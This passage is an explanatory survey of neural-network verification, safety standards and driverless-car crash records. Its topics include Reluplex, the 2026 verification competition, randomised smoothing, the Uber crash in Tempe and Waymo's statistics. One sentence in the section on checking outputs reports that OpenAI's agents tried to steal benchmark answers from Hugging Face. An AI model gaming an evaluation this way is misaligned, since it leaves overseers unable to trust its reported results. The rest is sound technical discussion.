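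Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties, and some of the failures were as useful as the proofs. Reluplex found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Another property was false for 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers decided on reflection that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification. Reluplex ran out of time on a third property, which covered almost all possible positions and speeds.

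### Two units by hand

An ACAS Xu network computes only weighted sums, apart from the max(0, …) in each unit. The simplex method, an algorithm from the 1940s, can efficiently determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution, but it can't handle the max directly because the max has two cases. A unit is on and passes its input along if the input is positive, and is off and outputs zero if the input is negative. Once a solver has assumed a case for every unit, the network is linear and the simplex method works. But each network has 300 units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

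A network with two units shows how a solver can avoid most of them. Let the input be x, and let

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. There are 2 × 2 = 4 cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | What this implies about x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Between 0 and 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Off | On | Between −1 and 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
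| On | On | Exactly 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Exactly 0 | 0 |

No case gives a y above 1, which proves the property. A solver can prove it faster by working out what each assumption implies. If a is on, then x is at least 0, so b's input is at most 0 and b outputs zero. One assumption settles both units, which leaves two cases instead of four. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 percent of the units into cases, the implied limits settled the rest. The proof about approaching aircraft took an average of about 1,240 splits per network.

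Reluplex also delays splitting. Suppose the engineer asks whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every quantity at zero and repairs one broken condition at a time. It raises y to 0.5, then a to 0.5 so that a + b = y, then x to 0.5 so that a = max(0, x). Now b's input is −0.5 and its output is 0, as required, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without splitting. Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. On eight simple test problems about the networks, a leading commercial solver solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

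No such trick can be relied on for every network. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A unit can therefore compute "or", and simple sums can supply "not" and "and". A question about a network can encode any logical puzzle built from these words, and nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

### Bound propagation and the 2026 competition

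Most current tools start with a less computationally demanding method called bound propagation, which tracks a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for the fact that a and b cannot both be large.

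A better version keeps track of x. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then a straight line limits its output:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. In deeper networks the lines become looser with each layer. When the final bound is too weak, the tools split some units or divide the input region, then repeat the calculation on the pieces, many of them in parallel on a graphics card.

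Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 3,373 questions in its main track. For each question, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample before time ran out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164, or 94 percent, and about three eighths of its answers were counterexamples. Its results varied widely by type of network:

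| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. In 2017 Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network on average to check one property, and it could not settle that property for four networks. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, where the questions included changes to as little as a single pixel. The much smaller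 transformers contain operations that are harder to bound.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that no permitted change alters the label. It is more informative than the 94 percent, which is not the share of a network's behaviour that anyone has proved safe. Among networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible, Ladner and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 35.5 percent on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value. That network labelled only 57.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. The best adversarially trained network scores 95.8 percent on unaltered photographs and 75 percent against known attacks. Engineers who want a proof currently have to accept much lower accuracy.

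Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight tools, including the winner once, for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is accepted unless somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The designers of those questions had removed pictures with known adversarial examples and warned that the set might not expose faulty verifiers.

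### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, only has to run the network, whereas bound propagation has to follow every unit in it. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.

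Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label and p_B the probability that it receives the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The most common label then stays the same after any change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

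The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary separates the pictures labelled A from the rest. If 90 percent of the noisy copies fall on A's side, the original is 1.28σ from the boundary. Moving the picture a distance r straight toward the boundary lowers A's probability to Φ(1.28 − r/σ) and can raise the runner-up's to Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). Both probabilities equal one half when r = 1.28σ = 0.64. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics, shows that no other shape of boundary makes A's probability fall faster.

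This works for a network of any size or design, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended the idea from altered pictures to altered training labels. The guarantee has several limits, however:

- It covers the majority vote over noisy copies. The original network, run once on the clean picture, may still be easy to fool.
- It does not show that the label is right. A network that confidently calls a truck a cat can have a large R.
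- It covers small total changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 picture to change by about 3/255, but in a picture with 150,528 values by less than half a brightness step. Rotating the picture usually exceeds it.
- Nobody knows p_A exactly, so it has to come from sampling. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, 99.9 percent confidence supports a radius of only 1.23 with σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises that to 1.91.

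More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise, so the guarantee reduces accuracy as well as requiring more computing time.

### Neuron coverage

When engineers can't prove that ordinary software is correct, they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that its tests have run. Aviation standards require a strict form of it for critical software. High coverage doesn't prove that a program works, but an instruction that no test has run could contain any mistake.

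*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, a version of test coverage for neural networks. A unit counts as covered if at least one test input makes its output exceed a chosen threshold. The DeepXplore program searches for inputs that activate new units and also make several similar networks disagree. Disagreement substitutes for a specification, because if two networks label the same picture differently, at least one must be wrong. The generated inputs covered 34.4 percent more units on average than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3 percent.

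The coverage figure itself proved less useful. The two-unit network above reaches 100 percent coverage with two tests, x = 1 and x = −1. In both tests y is 1, so the rule that y must not exceed 1 seems to hold. The rule fails if x can also be 2, but a tester guided only by coverage would have no reason to try that input, because coverage is already at 100 percent.

Experiments on real networks confirmed the problem. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 on one measure of robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a criterion modelled on the aviation rule, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Sets with more adversarial examples tended to have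 lower coverage (a correlation of −0.54), so an engineer who chose the set with the highest coverage would tend to choose one that revealed fewer failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested several coverage criteria and rarely found a significant positive relationship between coverage and the number of faults that test sets revealed.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, gave a likely reason. Unlike a variable or an instruction in a program, a unit in a network usually has no definite meaning, so activating it does not test any particular part of the task. Searching for new activations is still somewhat useful as a source of varied tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural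 Networks*, found this search less effective than gradient attacks, but adversarial training against those attacks did not fix the faults that the search had found.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Better solvers can't prove a property that nobody has specified. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019), in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, pointed out that ACAS Xu has a well-defined safety specification, unlike image recognition. An engineer can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles because the ACAS Xu inputs are angles, distances and speeds, whereas a camera supplies only pixels. Specifying "recognises pedestrians" in the same way would require a formula that decides whether any possible grid of pixels shows a pedestrian, and such a formula could replace the network.

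Researchers therefore mostly prove that a network's label stays the same under small changes to a particular photograph, which Hains and colleagues call a partial substitute. A person has to supply the meaning by labelling the photograph. The proof covers only images within the permitted change, and a second photograph of the same pedestrian, taken one step to the left, differs by far more than that.

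One way around this is to describe images by how a program could generate them. The 2026 competition included a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers had joined it to a second network that generates those images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. Engineers could then ask about positions and headings instead of pixels, and nine tools answered all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator never produces one.

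Text raises the same difficulty. Another set of questions concerned small text classifiers, such as one that recognises when someone is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and found the smallest box containing all the resulting lists of numbers. The tools had to determine whether the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

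### The case for wider guarantees

Some researchers want proofs to cover whole systems and their effects. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes in that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The model can include probabilities, in which case the proof gives an upper limit on the chance of harm. They argue mainly that tests cannot rule out rare failures, which matter more as systems become more capable. The specification can set a minimum requirement instead of defining good performance, like Rushby's requirement that a loaded aircraft stay balanced.

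Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give an example of such a minimum for a car's automatic emergency brake. If S is the set of safe states and EB(S) is the set of states that braking can lead to from S, the requirement is

EB(S) ⊆ S

In words, braking from a safe state always leaves the car in a safe state. This has the same form as Rushby's proof that no single rule could overload a grocery bag. The packing program had an exact record of the bag's contents, while the car has to estimate from sensor data where the cyclists are. If its network misses one, the car is not in the state that the proof assumes. Rueß and Burton also argue that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as a city street, because engineers don't know all the relevant conditions when they design the system.

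The model of the world can be wrong as well. One group of competition questions asked whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and α,β-CROWN answered all 80, 68 of them with proofs. In these questions, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics replaced the real equations. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone still has to show how closely a real drone in wind follows it.

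Bensalem and colleagues doubt that perfection is a realistic aim for learned systems, whose failures are easy to find. They suggest estimating how often each component fails and calculating how those failures combine in the whole system. This aim is more attainable, but the estimates depend on how often each situation arises in use, so distribution shift can invalidate them, just as it can invalidate ordinary test results. Full proofs remain most convincing where engineers control the environment or can describe it with a few measured quantities.

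### Checking the product instead of the producer

In mathematics, people can check an AI system's proof without knowing how the system works. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small core program that checks whether every step follows from the rules. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Both proofs have Lean versions. Nobody can explain in detail how the models found the proofs, but a wrong step would fail the check regardless of who or what wrote it.

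People still have to read the statement that Lean checked, because if the definition of VNP contained a mistake, a correct proof could establish something else. They also have to look for extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is far less work than checking the proof, and mathematicians already agree on what the definitions should be.

The same approach can work for a safety question if people can state exactly what makes an output acceptable and a checker can examine the output before anyone uses it. For example, an AI system could write a program together with a proof that the program never reads or writes outside its own memory. It could also write verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with no penalties, is largely the work of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the tool's developers directed for two months. The organisers hope eventually to require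 every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who wrote the tool.

Many safety questions do not meet these conditions. No checker can confirm that a picture contains no pedestrian, because that needs the missing formula. Advice to a patient may be harmful in ways that nobody can state in advance, and an AI agent's email or purchase may take effect before anyone has examined it. Even a perfect check of an answer does not limit what a system does to find it. An answer checker would have accepted the benchmark answers whether OpenAI's agents had worked them out or stolen them from Hugging Face, as they tried to do.

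## Safety standards and driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

Makers of aircraft and cars follow standards that prescribe how engineers specify, write, review and test software. Most safety-critical software has never been proved correct, so the standards rely on the theory that a careful process leaves few dangerous faults. The main ones are DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars, both from 2011.

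Both standards ask for more evidence where a failure could do more harm. ISO 26262 has engineers list the hazardous events a component could cause and rate each by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still control the car. The result is a level from A to D, with D the strictest. DO-178C uses levels from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. At the strict levels, much of the evidence is of three kinds:

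- Traceability: each requirement leads to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. Each piece of code also leads back to a requirement, so that the program does nothing without a reason.
- Review: people other than the programmer read the code and compare it with the requirements.
- Structural coverage: engineers measure code coverage, and at level A their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

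Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has asked for them. One test makes both conditions true, and two more each make a different condition false. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", those two tests would reveal the mistake. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

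Structural coverage is almost useless for testing a learned network. The code that runs AlexNet consists of a few loops that multiply, add and compare with zero, and a single photograph runs nearly all of it, even if the weights are random. Neuron coverage, which researchers proposed as a substitute, proved a poor guide to faults. Reviewers can read the loops, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights. Engineers can trace the requirement "recognise pedestrians" to the network as a whole, but they can't trace it to any single weight or give a reason for each weight.

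Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the 75 software methods in that standard. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside individual components and connect the components with ordinary code. Of the 34 methods for individual components, about 40 percent did not apply to learned ones, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others, such as testing inputs at the edges of the permitted range, applied unchanged, mostly because they don't depend on how the component works inside. A third group needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through code line by line, because a network can't be reviewed that way.

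The 40 percent counts methods and does not measure lost safety. Some of the methods address problems that a network does not have, such as confusing variable names, and the standard favors conventional programming languages in ways that also exclude some ordinary software. The missing specification matters more, because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state completely what a component must do. Salay and colleagues recommended relaxing that assumption for perception and requiring partial specifications instead. For instance, a partial specification could state that pedestrians are always less than nine feet tall, which would let a program reject any taller "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a follow-up, proposed requirement-by-requirement changes to the standard, but described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "still in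 its infancy".

### How many miles a test would need

Testing the finished system can't easily make up for the missing evidence. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05:

exp(−pn) = 0.05, so p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for a given number of hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate per hour is below about three divided by that number. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded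 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software. The aviation software standard DO-178C accordingly relies on evidence about the development process instead of a measured failure rate.

A different calculation is just as discouraging. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Engineers usually know more at the start, but they need evidence from outside the test to justify it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest".

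In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

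Injuries are much easier to study. Americans reported 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini noted that this argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driverless car companies update their software often. On a strict reading, each update resets the count of miles to zero, unless engineers can show by other means that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

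### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what Uber's software had done. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon after.

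| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
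| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By 2018 driverless cars generally used learned networks to classify objects, so the middle column is the part of this record most likely to reflect learned behaviour. The classifications were poor, since the system never identified her as a pedestrian, but it did detect a large object on the road early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Within Uber's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

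The right-hand column shows the effect of rules that people had designed. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane, but after each change the software could no longer use those positions to calculate her speed. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

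The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, another rule prevented hard braking unless it could avoid the collision entirely. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

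The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had looked down toward a mobile phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The board also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

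Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that the factory braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

The crash is therefore weak evidence against learned networks themselves. The surrounding program relied on stable classifications from a component that could not provide them. Engineers could have found this problem by testing the path predictor on a tracked object whose label kept changing. Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times.

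### Standards for learned components

The NTSB found that Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of harm from a malfunction, so a crash without a malfunction falls outside its scope. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when everything works as designed, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, a classifier that was never trained on images of people pushing bicycles, or a driver who trusts the car too much. It classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. They can't list every unknown situation, so they have to judge when they have searched enough.

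UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, calls for a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones. The claim that a car is acceptably safe without a driver in central Phoenix might depend on claims that it detects pedestrians at night, leaves enough room to stop, and pulls over if a sensor fails. The evidence for pedestrian detection could be a measured detection rate, but the safety case must also include reasons to believe that the test pictures resemble Phoenix at night. A reviewer could ask how many of the pictures show people crossing away from a crosswalk or pushing bicycles.

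A safety case can combine tests, proofs, process records and experience on the road, which suits learned components because no single method is enough to assess them. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. UL 4600 is meant to counter this bias with long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the safety case must address, and with independent assessment.

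Two newer documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It requires engineers to specify the dataset, analyse it for gaps and maintain it, as they would other safety-related parts of the design. The second document, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out an approach called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, test the trained model, then check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves the same way.

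| Document | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Full international standard since 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary standard since 2020, with a third edition in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Preliminary specification since December 2024 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Expanded guidance in 2024, formal proposal for consultation in November 2025 |

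EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not ones that replace the pilot. None of the four documents sets a maximum error rate for pedestrian detectors. Where methods are missing, the documents mainly require developers to justify their data and tests, so their value depends on how critically someone reviews that justification.

### Simple monitors around a network

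Engineers can also limit the damage a network can do by placing a simpler program between it and the controls. The network proposes an action, and this program, a runtime monitor, blocks it if it breaks a safety rule. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate, the car needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 4 + 28.6 = 32.6 metres. A monitor could brake whenever an obstacle in the lane is closer than that. Engineers can trace, review and test such a rule with ordinary methods, however complicated the network is. In Tempe, the rule would not have depended on whether the obstacle was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

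The monitor still needs the obstacle's location. If that information comes from the same network, the monitor shares the network's mistakes, so it should use a separate sensor or method. False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in every 10,000 checks would make the car brake hard for no reason three or four times an hour. Uber's one-second delay was a bad way to deal with false alarms.

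Salay and colleagues suggested running several pedestrian detectors with different designs and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. Butler and Finelli had already questioned this assumption for programs written by separate teams. The assumption is even harder to defend for neural networks, which often make the same mistakes despite having different designs.

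### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles, enough to compare them directly with human drivers.

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024. The figures for human drivers came from police reports for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because Waymo did not yet use them.

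The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Operators must report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 159 of the 736 incidents across all operators as definite or possible police matters, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

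| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| One vehicle only | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

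Overall, Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse.

Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These results depend heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the 82 percent is only an estimate. As a rough check, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 55 percent below the institute's unadjusted human average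 of 1.49.

Another complication is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect for driverless cars from all operators. Among fairly serious crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent.

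Jang's study also illustrates a risk of using AI in the evaluation itself. A language model classified the operators' crash descriptions. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to estimate that driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as other vehicles ran into them. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

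The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The five cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. At the human rate in the institute's data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so Waymo's record of none over that distance could easily be luck. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if no deaths occur and the software stays the same. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

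Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, though the recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June 2026 because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

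Stopping for a school bus is the kind of minimum competency that Rushby wanted engineers to specify, and a car can fail to do it many times without affecting its crash rate.

### One network from camera to steering

Uber's software passed information from one stage to the next, so investigators could list its classifications and predictions. An end-to-end system has no such stages. In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia trained one, a convolutional network with about 250,000 parameters that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's steering and a human driver's.

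Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Nvidia's team added cameras to the left and right of a central camera, treated the side cameras' images as views from a car that had drifted, and changed the steering command to return the car to its lane position. On a typical local drive, the car steered itself 98 percent of the time. The team counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, so this was equivalent to one intervention every five minutes.

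Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage the use of end-to-end networks. The standard is designed for systems with a stable set of components that engineers can understand and test separately. Even if researchers found parts with distinct functions inside an end-to-end network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them. An end-to-end network may also need far more data. If three components must each handle 1,000 situations, engineers can test them separately with 3,000 cases, but there are a billion combinations.

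Dividing a system into stages also has drawbacks. In Tempe, the fatal loss of information happened at a boundary that people had designed between classification and path prediction. A network trained as a whole might have learned to keep using Herzberg's movement even when it couldn't reliably classify her. Avoiding such losses is the main argument for end-to-end driving, which Tesla adopted for its driver-assistance software in 2024. Waymo's cars also rely heavily on learned networks, and their record shows that cars using such networks can have a low crash rate, but it doesn't show that any end-to-end system is equally safe. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo's cars with human drivers, because other operators of driverless cars published little or no mileage data.

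### Whether statistics can replace an explanation

London and Hinton argued that in medicine good results may matter more than an explanation, and the same argument can be made for driverless cars. Society already judges human drivers largely by results, since insurers set prices by counting claims. If a driverless service injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, withdrawing it until researchers can explain its networks would probably cause more injuries.

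The opposing argument is that statistics arrive too late and cover too little. Someone has to allow the first million miles before any record exists. A record from Phoenix is weak evidence about driving in snow, and a record from last year's software may not apply to this year's. A low average crash rate also doesn't explain why a car passes stopped school buses or show whether an update has fixed the problem.

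The two arguments apply to different decisions. The injury figures are strong enough to support keeping Waymo's service running where it already operates. They can't by themselves justify releasing new software or entering a city with a different climate. Waymo instead uses a separate set of tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. Those internal judgements matter most for the risk of death, which the public record is still too short to establish. Safety is hardest for outsiders to assess when an operator runs a single end-to-end network and publishes no mileage, because they can't calculate a crash rate or examine the intermediate steps that investigators used in Tempe.

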